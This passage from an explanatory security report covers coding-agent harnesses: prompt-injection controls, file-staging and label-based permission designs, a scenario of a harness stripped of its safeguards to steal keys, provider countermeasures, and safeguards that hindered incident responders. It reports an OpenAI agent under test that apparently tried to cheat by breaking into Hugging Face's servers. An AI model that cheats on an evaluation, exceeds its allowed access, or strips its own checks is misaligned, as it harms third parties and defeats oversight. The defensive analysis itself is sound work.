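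The absolute figures depend heavily on the model. GLM-5.2 followed most of the planted instructions when nothing stopped it, and with a more resistant model the controls would have fewer attacks to block. In the runs without automatic approval, another model reviewed the permission requests, so the 29.2% doesn't show how well a person would have reviewed them. The comparison between on and off is more reliable because everything else stayed the same.

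Administrators may also struggle to find out which controls they have, let alone verify them. The researchers looked for ten mechanisms in each of 40 harnesses. Of the 400 cases, they found the mechanism present in 205 and absent in 83, and couldn't tell in the other 112. For closed-source products, they couldn't tell in 53% of cases.

### Holding changes back until the user accepts them

Zhong and colleagues concluded from their 290 reports that the checks should apply to files, where a command's effects appear, rather than to the command's text. They built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's ordinary file system. The agent seems to change files as usual, but YoloFS keeps the changes in a separate area until the user accepts them.

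After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed. It also saves the state of the files, so the agent can go back to an earlier point without erasing the record of what it did. Going back doesn't protect secrets, because reading a file can't be undone, so YoloFS also has rules for particular folders and asks the user when the agent first tries to open something that no rule covers.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documents. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten of the 11. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it mistook the damage for a normal result of the command, but the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and needed 0.4 answers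 from the user per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 without it.

The part of YoloFS that runs inside the operating system has about 2,500 lines of code, much closer to Anderson's idea of a small monitor than any harness is, but the surrounding operating system is still enormous. The protection also depends on how the agent is connected to YoloFS. In the researchers' set-up, a hook in the harness sends each command through YoloFS, and a fork of the harness could skip the hook. Users can also start the whole agent inside YoloFS, and that protection would stay in place even if the harness were replaced.

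The user still has to review the changes at the end. One review is easier than a hundred interruptions, but a tired user could accept a long list of changes without reading it. YoloFS also doesn't limit what the agent sends over the network.

### A layered design

Rehberger's attack and others like it consist of steps that look harmless individually. In November 2026, Hegelich and colleagues proposed ActiveSecHarness, a harness design that keeps track of earlier steps. Its main principle is that a model may propose actions but may never decide what it has permission to do.

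The design has four levels of authority. Worker agents are trusted least. They have no network access by default and can use only certain folders and tools. Supervising agents and reviewers get wider permissions for a short time. Above them is the human user, who sees a decoded version of any disguised command before approving it. At the top, a fixed set of ordinary programs called Ring 0 checks every tool call and can overrule the other levels, including the user's approval. When one agent delegates work to another, it passes on a signed token, and the second agent's permissions can be no wider than the first's.

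Ring 0 also gives each session and file two labels. One records how far to trust the source, from trusted through sanitised and derived to untrusted, and the other records whether the contents are public or sensitive. When an agent reads a file, its session takes the worse value of each label, and any file it then writes takes on the session's labels in the same way.

When an agent reads a bug report from a stranger, its session becomes untrusted and public, and it can do little except look at local files. After it condenses the report into a structured summary, the session becomes derived and public, so it can edit code and run tests without a network. If it then reads a password, the session becomes sensitive, and Ring 0 blocks network access and arbitrary shell commands. Passing the password to a second agent through a shared file doesn't avoid these restrictions, because the second agent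 picks up the sensitive label when it reads the file.

The researchers tested the design on 252 recorded tool calls, of which 132 were attacks and 120 were ordinary programming work. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 43.9% of the attacks. A small language model acting as judge blocked all of them, but also 98.3% of the ordinary work. Ring 0 blocked 93.9% of the attacks and none of the ordinary work. After the researchers added five rules for attacks it had missed, it blocked 100% of the attacks.

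The 93.9% figure is more useful than the later score, which comes from the same cases that the new rules were written to cover. Even 93.9% may overstate how well the design works, since the same team chose the attacks and built the defence. The comparison with the language model is weak evidence against classifiers in general. The judge had only 4 billion parameters and wrongly blocked 98.3% of ordinary actions, whereas Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks 0.4%.

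A smaller experiment tested whether the labels help, using 12 attacks and 12 ordinary jobs, each with five steps. Rules that judged each step separately missed four of the attacks, even though the researchers had fitted them perfectly to the user's work. A simpler system, which restricted an agent as soon as it had read anything from outside, stopped every attack but also blocked ten of the ordinary jobs. Ring 0 stopped every attack without blocking any ordinary jobs. Because the sample was small, the true rate at which Ring 0 wrongly blocks work could be as high as 26%.

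These tests all fed prepared tool calls to the checks instead of running a live agent, so they don't show how much work an agent would finish under the design or how attackers would adapt to it. Ring 0 protects against a confused or manipulated agent, but it is part of the harness, so anyone who replaces the whole harness replaces Ring 0 too, unless an administrator runs the checks outside the harness.

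### One altered harness on two machines

Suppose someone takes a coding agent, deletes its permission rules, permission prompts, classifier and hooks, and adds an instruction to find private keys and send them away. A developer installs this copy on a company laptop, expecting fewer interruptions.

The developer has no administrator rights on the laptop, and the company's code exists only in a virtual machine that holds one project. A launcher set up by the administrator starts any agent there inside a sandbox, where the agent can write only to the project folder. A filter on the company's network lets the virtual machine reach the model provider, the code-hosting site and the company's own store of approved packages. The virtual machine holds a credential that can push code to one working branch and expires that evening.

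An allowlist of programs might have kept the altered harness from starting. Suppose it starts anyway and shows no permission prompts. The sandbox lets it write to the project, so it deletes a folder of tests, and the developer loses any work that isn't on the code-hosting site. The harness then looks for private keys but doesn't find them, because they are on the laptop, outside the virtual machine.

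Next, it tries to send the source code to its maker's server. The network filter blocks the connection and records the attempt, which may be the company's first sign that something is wrong. The filter also blocks the program's attempt to reach a model with no refusals, so the program has to keep using the company's provider, whose refusals and monitoring still apply. The program then pushes a harmful change to the working branch, where a colleague may notice it before it reaches the main code. Source code could still leave through the model provider's service, because the filter has to allow that address.

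If the attacker runs the altered copy on their own server, they are the administrator, so there is no sandbox, filter or narrow credential unless they want one. The agent can write anywhere, contact any address and use any model the attacker can get. Anderson says that the reference monitor assumes a system that reliably identifies its users, with protected equipment and communications. The company can arrange this for its laptops, but not for somebody else's server.

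The attacker might even keep a sandbox for their own safety. A good sandbox could have stopped the agent in the Unit 42 case from exposing its owner's files, but it would not have protected the hacker's targets. Their protection has to come from checks on their own computers. For example, if the agent tries a stolen password that has expired, the company's mail server will reject it whichever harness sends it.

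## What model providers and network defenders can do

When an attacker owns both the machine and the harness, the only controls that still restrain them run on the model provider's or the target's computers.

### What a provider can see

The harness resends the whole conversation to the provider at every step, so the provider receives what the agent finds as it explores a victim's network. An altered harness can leave details out, but the model then has less information.

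In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) show how much investigators can reconstruct from these records. They matched the activity of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of banned users to MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attackers' methods, and counted 13,873 actions using 482 different methods.

Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare their attacks. About 69% had it build tools, usually malware, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Those 54 averaged 56.4 on Anthropic's 0-to-100 risk scale, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, but some of that gap exists because the scale gives extra weight to such hands-on methods. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Anthropic says better detection may explain part of the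 rise.

Counting the methods each account uses doesn't identify the most dangerous accounts. GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign of September 2025, had a risk score of 100 and used 30 methods, but several low-risk accounts used more. Anthropic now looks for patterns across many requests, such as a model carrying out a long series of steps and choosing its own next target.

An attacker's choice of harness was also a poor indicator of risk. About 80% of the attackers misused Claude Code, and their risk scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who used only the chat website or connected their own software. A provider therefore learns much more from the content of a request than from which program sent it.

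### Measures against an account

Providers have several ways to act on what they see, and most work much better against an attacker's own account than against a stolen key.

| Measure | Effect on an attacker with their own account | Effect on an attacker with a stolen key | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a request | Stops it, unless the attacker disguises it well enough | The same | Blocks some legitimate security work |
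| Banning the account | Ends access until the attacker opens another | Cuts off the victim too | Mistaken bans |
| Revoking a key | Little, unless the provider also bans the account | Ends the theft once somebody notices it | The owner's software stops until they replace the key |
| Checking identity | Makes each new account more expensive | None, because the owner has already passed | Delay and less privacy |
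| Limiting regions | Forces the attacker to find a relay | None, if the owner is in a permitted country | People in other countries lose access |
| Vetting users of stronger models | Keeps those models out of reach | Depends on which models the owner can use | Defenders have to apply, perhaps during an attack |

Blocking is the fastest measure. Anthropic's most capable models have safeguards that stop prohibited requests as they arrive, such as requests for help with ransomware or mass data theft. A ban usually comes after the attacker has received some help.

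Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return, but criminals already defeat them on other services. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking group that attacked hotel booking companies and then AI vendors, ran bots that opened accounts on exchanges and online marketplaces. According to Anthropic, the group automated the identity verification and stored the approved accounts for later use. It also built fake verification sites that passed victims through the real check and captured the approved session. Anthropic doesn't say that the group used these methods to open accounts with AI companies, but similar checks there would have the same weaknesses.

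Revoking a stolen key works immediately, but somebody has to notice the theft. In March 2026, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was running agents on a personal cloud server. METR (2026) explains that a flaw in the researcher's app silently switched off its login check, exposing the server to the internet for several days. The attacker asked an agent for its access key and got it. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that the attacker used the key for three weeks. METR's tests normally consume huge numbers of tokens and produce odd errors, so the extra use didn't stand out, and a provider watching the account would have had similar trouble spotting it.

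The breach of OpenCode in October 2026 exposed many customers' keys at once. OpenCode's open-source agent runs on the user's computer, but the company also sells Console, a service that stores a team's keys for several model providers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) quotes an email in which the company told users that somebody had entered an old system it was shutting down. The breach affected 1.4% of Console users.

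Some victims learned of the theft from their bills. According to Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026), one user estimated a loss of $1,700. Anthropic revoked the Claude keys it considered compromised, Google suspended projects that showed signs of misuse, and OpenAI helped refund the stolen credits. A spending limit on each key would have capped these losses even if nobody had noticed the theft.

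Anthropic found that attackers often use their first access to create new keys and login sessions in the victim's accounts, and these still work after the victim replaces the stolen key. Okta, which sells login software, says some AI providers respond to a suspected account takeover by logging the user out and removing the stored payment card, which limits the bill without banning the victim.

Regional limits depend on knowing where a request really comes from. The hacker in Zhuhai, for example, reached Claude Code and Codex's services through a relay. Such limits can also affect many more honest people than attackers. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for people who weren't American citizens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions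 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that access returned on 1 July.

Vetted access lets a provider reserve its strongest or least restricted models for people it has checked. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved defenders do work that could help either attackers or defenders. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic studies what its most capable model can do in an attack before offering it to the public. Some attackers try to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and vetted users. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen such routes without success.

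### Proving that the client is genuine

A provider could also try to refuse requests from altered harnesses, but its servers would need proof that each request came from the genuine program (the client).

Anthropic has done something like this since January 2026. VentureBeat reports that Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, said then that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". The code that leaked in March showed one such safeguard, in which a low-level part of the program computes a value for each request and Anthropic's server checks whether it is correct.

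A client's proof that it is genuine is much weaker than a signature on a release. A publisher signs with a key that never leaves the publisher, but a client has to produce its proof on the user's machine, so everything the proof requires must be on that machine. The owner can inspect the program while it runs and, with enough effort, work out how to produce the same proof. The maker can hide the method and change it with each update, which slows imitators but doesn't stop them permanently.

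Attackers can also steal the login token stored on the user's machine. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* describes a companion tool for Codex that spent a month copying its users' tokens to a server linked to its author. The tool's author said no third party received them. Arcade points out in its account of another company's breach that a provider can't tell a stolen token from a legitimate session. A security chip could hold a secret that nobody can copy off the machine, but malware there might still be able to make the chip use it.

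Even a perfect check that requests come from the genuine client would stop few of the recorded attackers, because most of them used that client. An attacker can also control the genuine client from outside. OpenClaw users did this in 2026, running OpenClaw through Claude Code to keep using their Claude subscriptions. Anthropic also lets customers who pay by the token use any harness, so an attacker who steals one of their keys faces no client check.

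### The dispute over third-party harnesses

The January safeguards mainly protected Anthropic's pricing. A Claude subscription costs a flat fee of up to $200 a month, and Anthropic controls how fast Claude Code can use it. OpenCode, Cline and other harnesses signed in with their users' subscriptions and identified themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, so their users could run agents all night for the flat fee. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, written by a developer who uses both Claude Code and OpenCode, estimates that a $200 subscriber could use between $1,000 and $5,800 worth of computing.

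On 9 January, Anthropic blocked these harnesses without notice. Shihipar said they introduced bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't diagnose, and VentureBeat adds that users often blame the model when a harness fails. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, later said more directly that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic pauses token-based pricing for Claude Agent SDK* (2026).

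Many developers were angry about the block. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called it "very customer hostile". Others thought Anthropic had been lenient, since it could have charged people for their past use. The company's abuse filters also banned some users by mistake, and it had to restore their accounts.

Anthropic sent OpenCode legal demands in March, and OpenCode removed its support for Claude subscriptions. OpenAI, by contrast, let its subscribers use several outside harnesses, while Google restricted Gemini subscribers who had connected through OpenClaw. In May, Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for use outside its own products, but it paused the plan in June just before it was due to start.

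Anthropic has a good case for limiting a discount to its own product, especially since anyone could still use Claude in another harness at full price. But the developers have good reason to object to how it did so, because people lost working tools overnight and Anthropic didn't spell out the rule in its consumer terms until February.

The block probably did little for security. Posing as Claude Code is poor evidence of bad intent when thousands of honest people use software that does it. A provider would learn more if outside harnesses could identify themselves without losing access. Some of the developers who left may also have moved to providers that monitor less.

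### Safeguards that refuse defenders

Monitoring and refusals also hinder people responding to an attack, because investigating an intrusion involves the same commands and malicious code as the intrusion itself.

In July 2026, safeguards on commercial AI models hindered Hugging Face's response to an intrusion. A malicious dataset had run code on one of its servers, and over a weekend the intruder collected credentials and moved into several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team wanted AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. This meant sending real attack commands to the commercial models, whose safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" and blocked the requests.

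The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own hardware. It finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and neither the attacker's data nor the exposed credentials left the company. Hugging Face had the hardware and skill to do this, which many victims would lack. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it, but says that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

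Hugging Face didn't yet know that the intruder was an OpenAI agent taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards. The safeguards therefore restricted Hugging Face more than the agent. Hugging Face later concluded that the agent was trying to cheat on the test and had guessed that the site might hold the answers, according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

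OpenCode had the same problem in October. Its co-founder, Dax Raad, said that attackers tried to get in continuously for 48 hours and that the models his team used to study the malicious code refused to process it. Infobae reports that OpenCode solved this by joining Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme that gives verified defenders access to less restricted models.

A vetted programme gives investigators stronger models without requiring their own hardware, but the provider has to approve them and receives the evidence, including any stolen passwords in it. An open-weight model run on their own hardware needs no approval and keeps the evidence private, but it may be less capable. Neither company has said how much time it lost before it found its solution, so the harm to the two investigations is hard to judge.

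### When nobody runs the model but the attacker

None of a provider's measures work when an attacker runs an open-weight model on private hardware, because no company receives the requests and there is no account to ban or key to revoke. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless".

The 2026 debate over open weights is about whether this loss of control outweighs the benefits. The companies that signed the July letter against prohibition conceded that open models have "real and distinct risks". Besides their point about defenders, they argued that open models let outsiders find and fix weaknesses.

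The argument for closed models is that their makers can discover misuse and act on it. In an example from CBS News, Anthropic found, banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Nobody could have done this if those people had been running a model on their own computers.

Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

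Amodei and the signatories also disagree about whether openness makes safeguards easier to develop. Part of the dispute comes from confusing that question with whether the safeguards will stop attackers. Public parameters help researchers study how a model refuses and how its refusals fail, which can lead to better safeguards. But an attacker who has the parameters will remove those safeguards.

A ban also can't recall open models that people have already downloaded, and an American ban wouldn't stop the Chinese companies that make many of the strongest open models. A ban could still delay the release of more capable ones. This has some value because, as long as only closed models can find a certain kind of flaw, their makers can give defenders an early chance to fix it.

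Closed models can also lose part of that lead through distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the answers of a more expensive one. OpenCode said its breach was related to a large-scale distillation attack, though some security specialists doubt this and think it may have been an ordinary theft. If OpenCode is right, stolen keys can also help build models that no provider monitors.

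### Detection at the target

An organisation under attack usually can't tell which harness or model the attacker is using, and it rarely needs to know. It can still see logins, connections, commands and files being opened on its own computers. An altered harness leaves the same kinds of evidence as an unaltered one.

Language models can help defenders detect intrusions. At Hugging Face, a model sorted the company's security alerts, and a group of related signals exposed the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's discovery of the intrusion to 20 July, four days after Hugging Face published its disclosure. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face for help revoking credentials it had found in its own investigation, it learned that the company had already revoked them.

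Automated attacks are often easy to notice because they do so much so quickly. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes Google's analysts as saying that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code. The analysts expect the tools to become stealthier. The intruder at Hugging Face already mixed decoy actions with real ones and moved its control servers between public services.

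Agents like those of GTG-20006 can rewrite malware once security products recognise it, so defenders also need to look for unusual behaviour. Rapid7, a security company, advises watching for jobs that suddenly do something outside their purpose, such as a dataset-processing program that starts reading stored passwords. Some of GTG-20006's malware stopped the victim's security software from updating, which defenders could also look for.

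Elastic, which also sells security software, says its existing rules cover the kinds of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face attack. The claim is plausible because the steps were familiar, but Elastic matched its rules to the attack after the details were public. At the time, a customer would have had to notice the alerts among many others.

Patching and careful handling of credentials work against any agent because they remove what the attack depends on. An agent with a better model may find an unpatched server sooner, but it can't use a flaw that the owner has fixed. Google says AI-assisted intrusions still rely on compromised credentials and unpatched systems.

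Owners have less time to apply a patch now that some attackers automatically turn patches into attacks. Patching also can't stop a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw before the software's maker has released a fix. Google counted 22 of these in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. An organisation has to assume some attacks will succeed, and limit what each account and server can reach.

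Leaked credentials are the easier problem to fix. Anthropic found that most of the intrusions by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates began with compromised credentials. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that developers had left in the code. Developers can defeat that search by keeping keys out of their apps, and expiry dates limit how long a leaked key works.

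Recovery also requires care. In one of Anthropic's cases, a hacktivist had tampered with a victim's backups, so restoring them would have let the hacktivist back in. Hugging Face closed the flaws the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. The company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, because the intruder had spread over a weekend.
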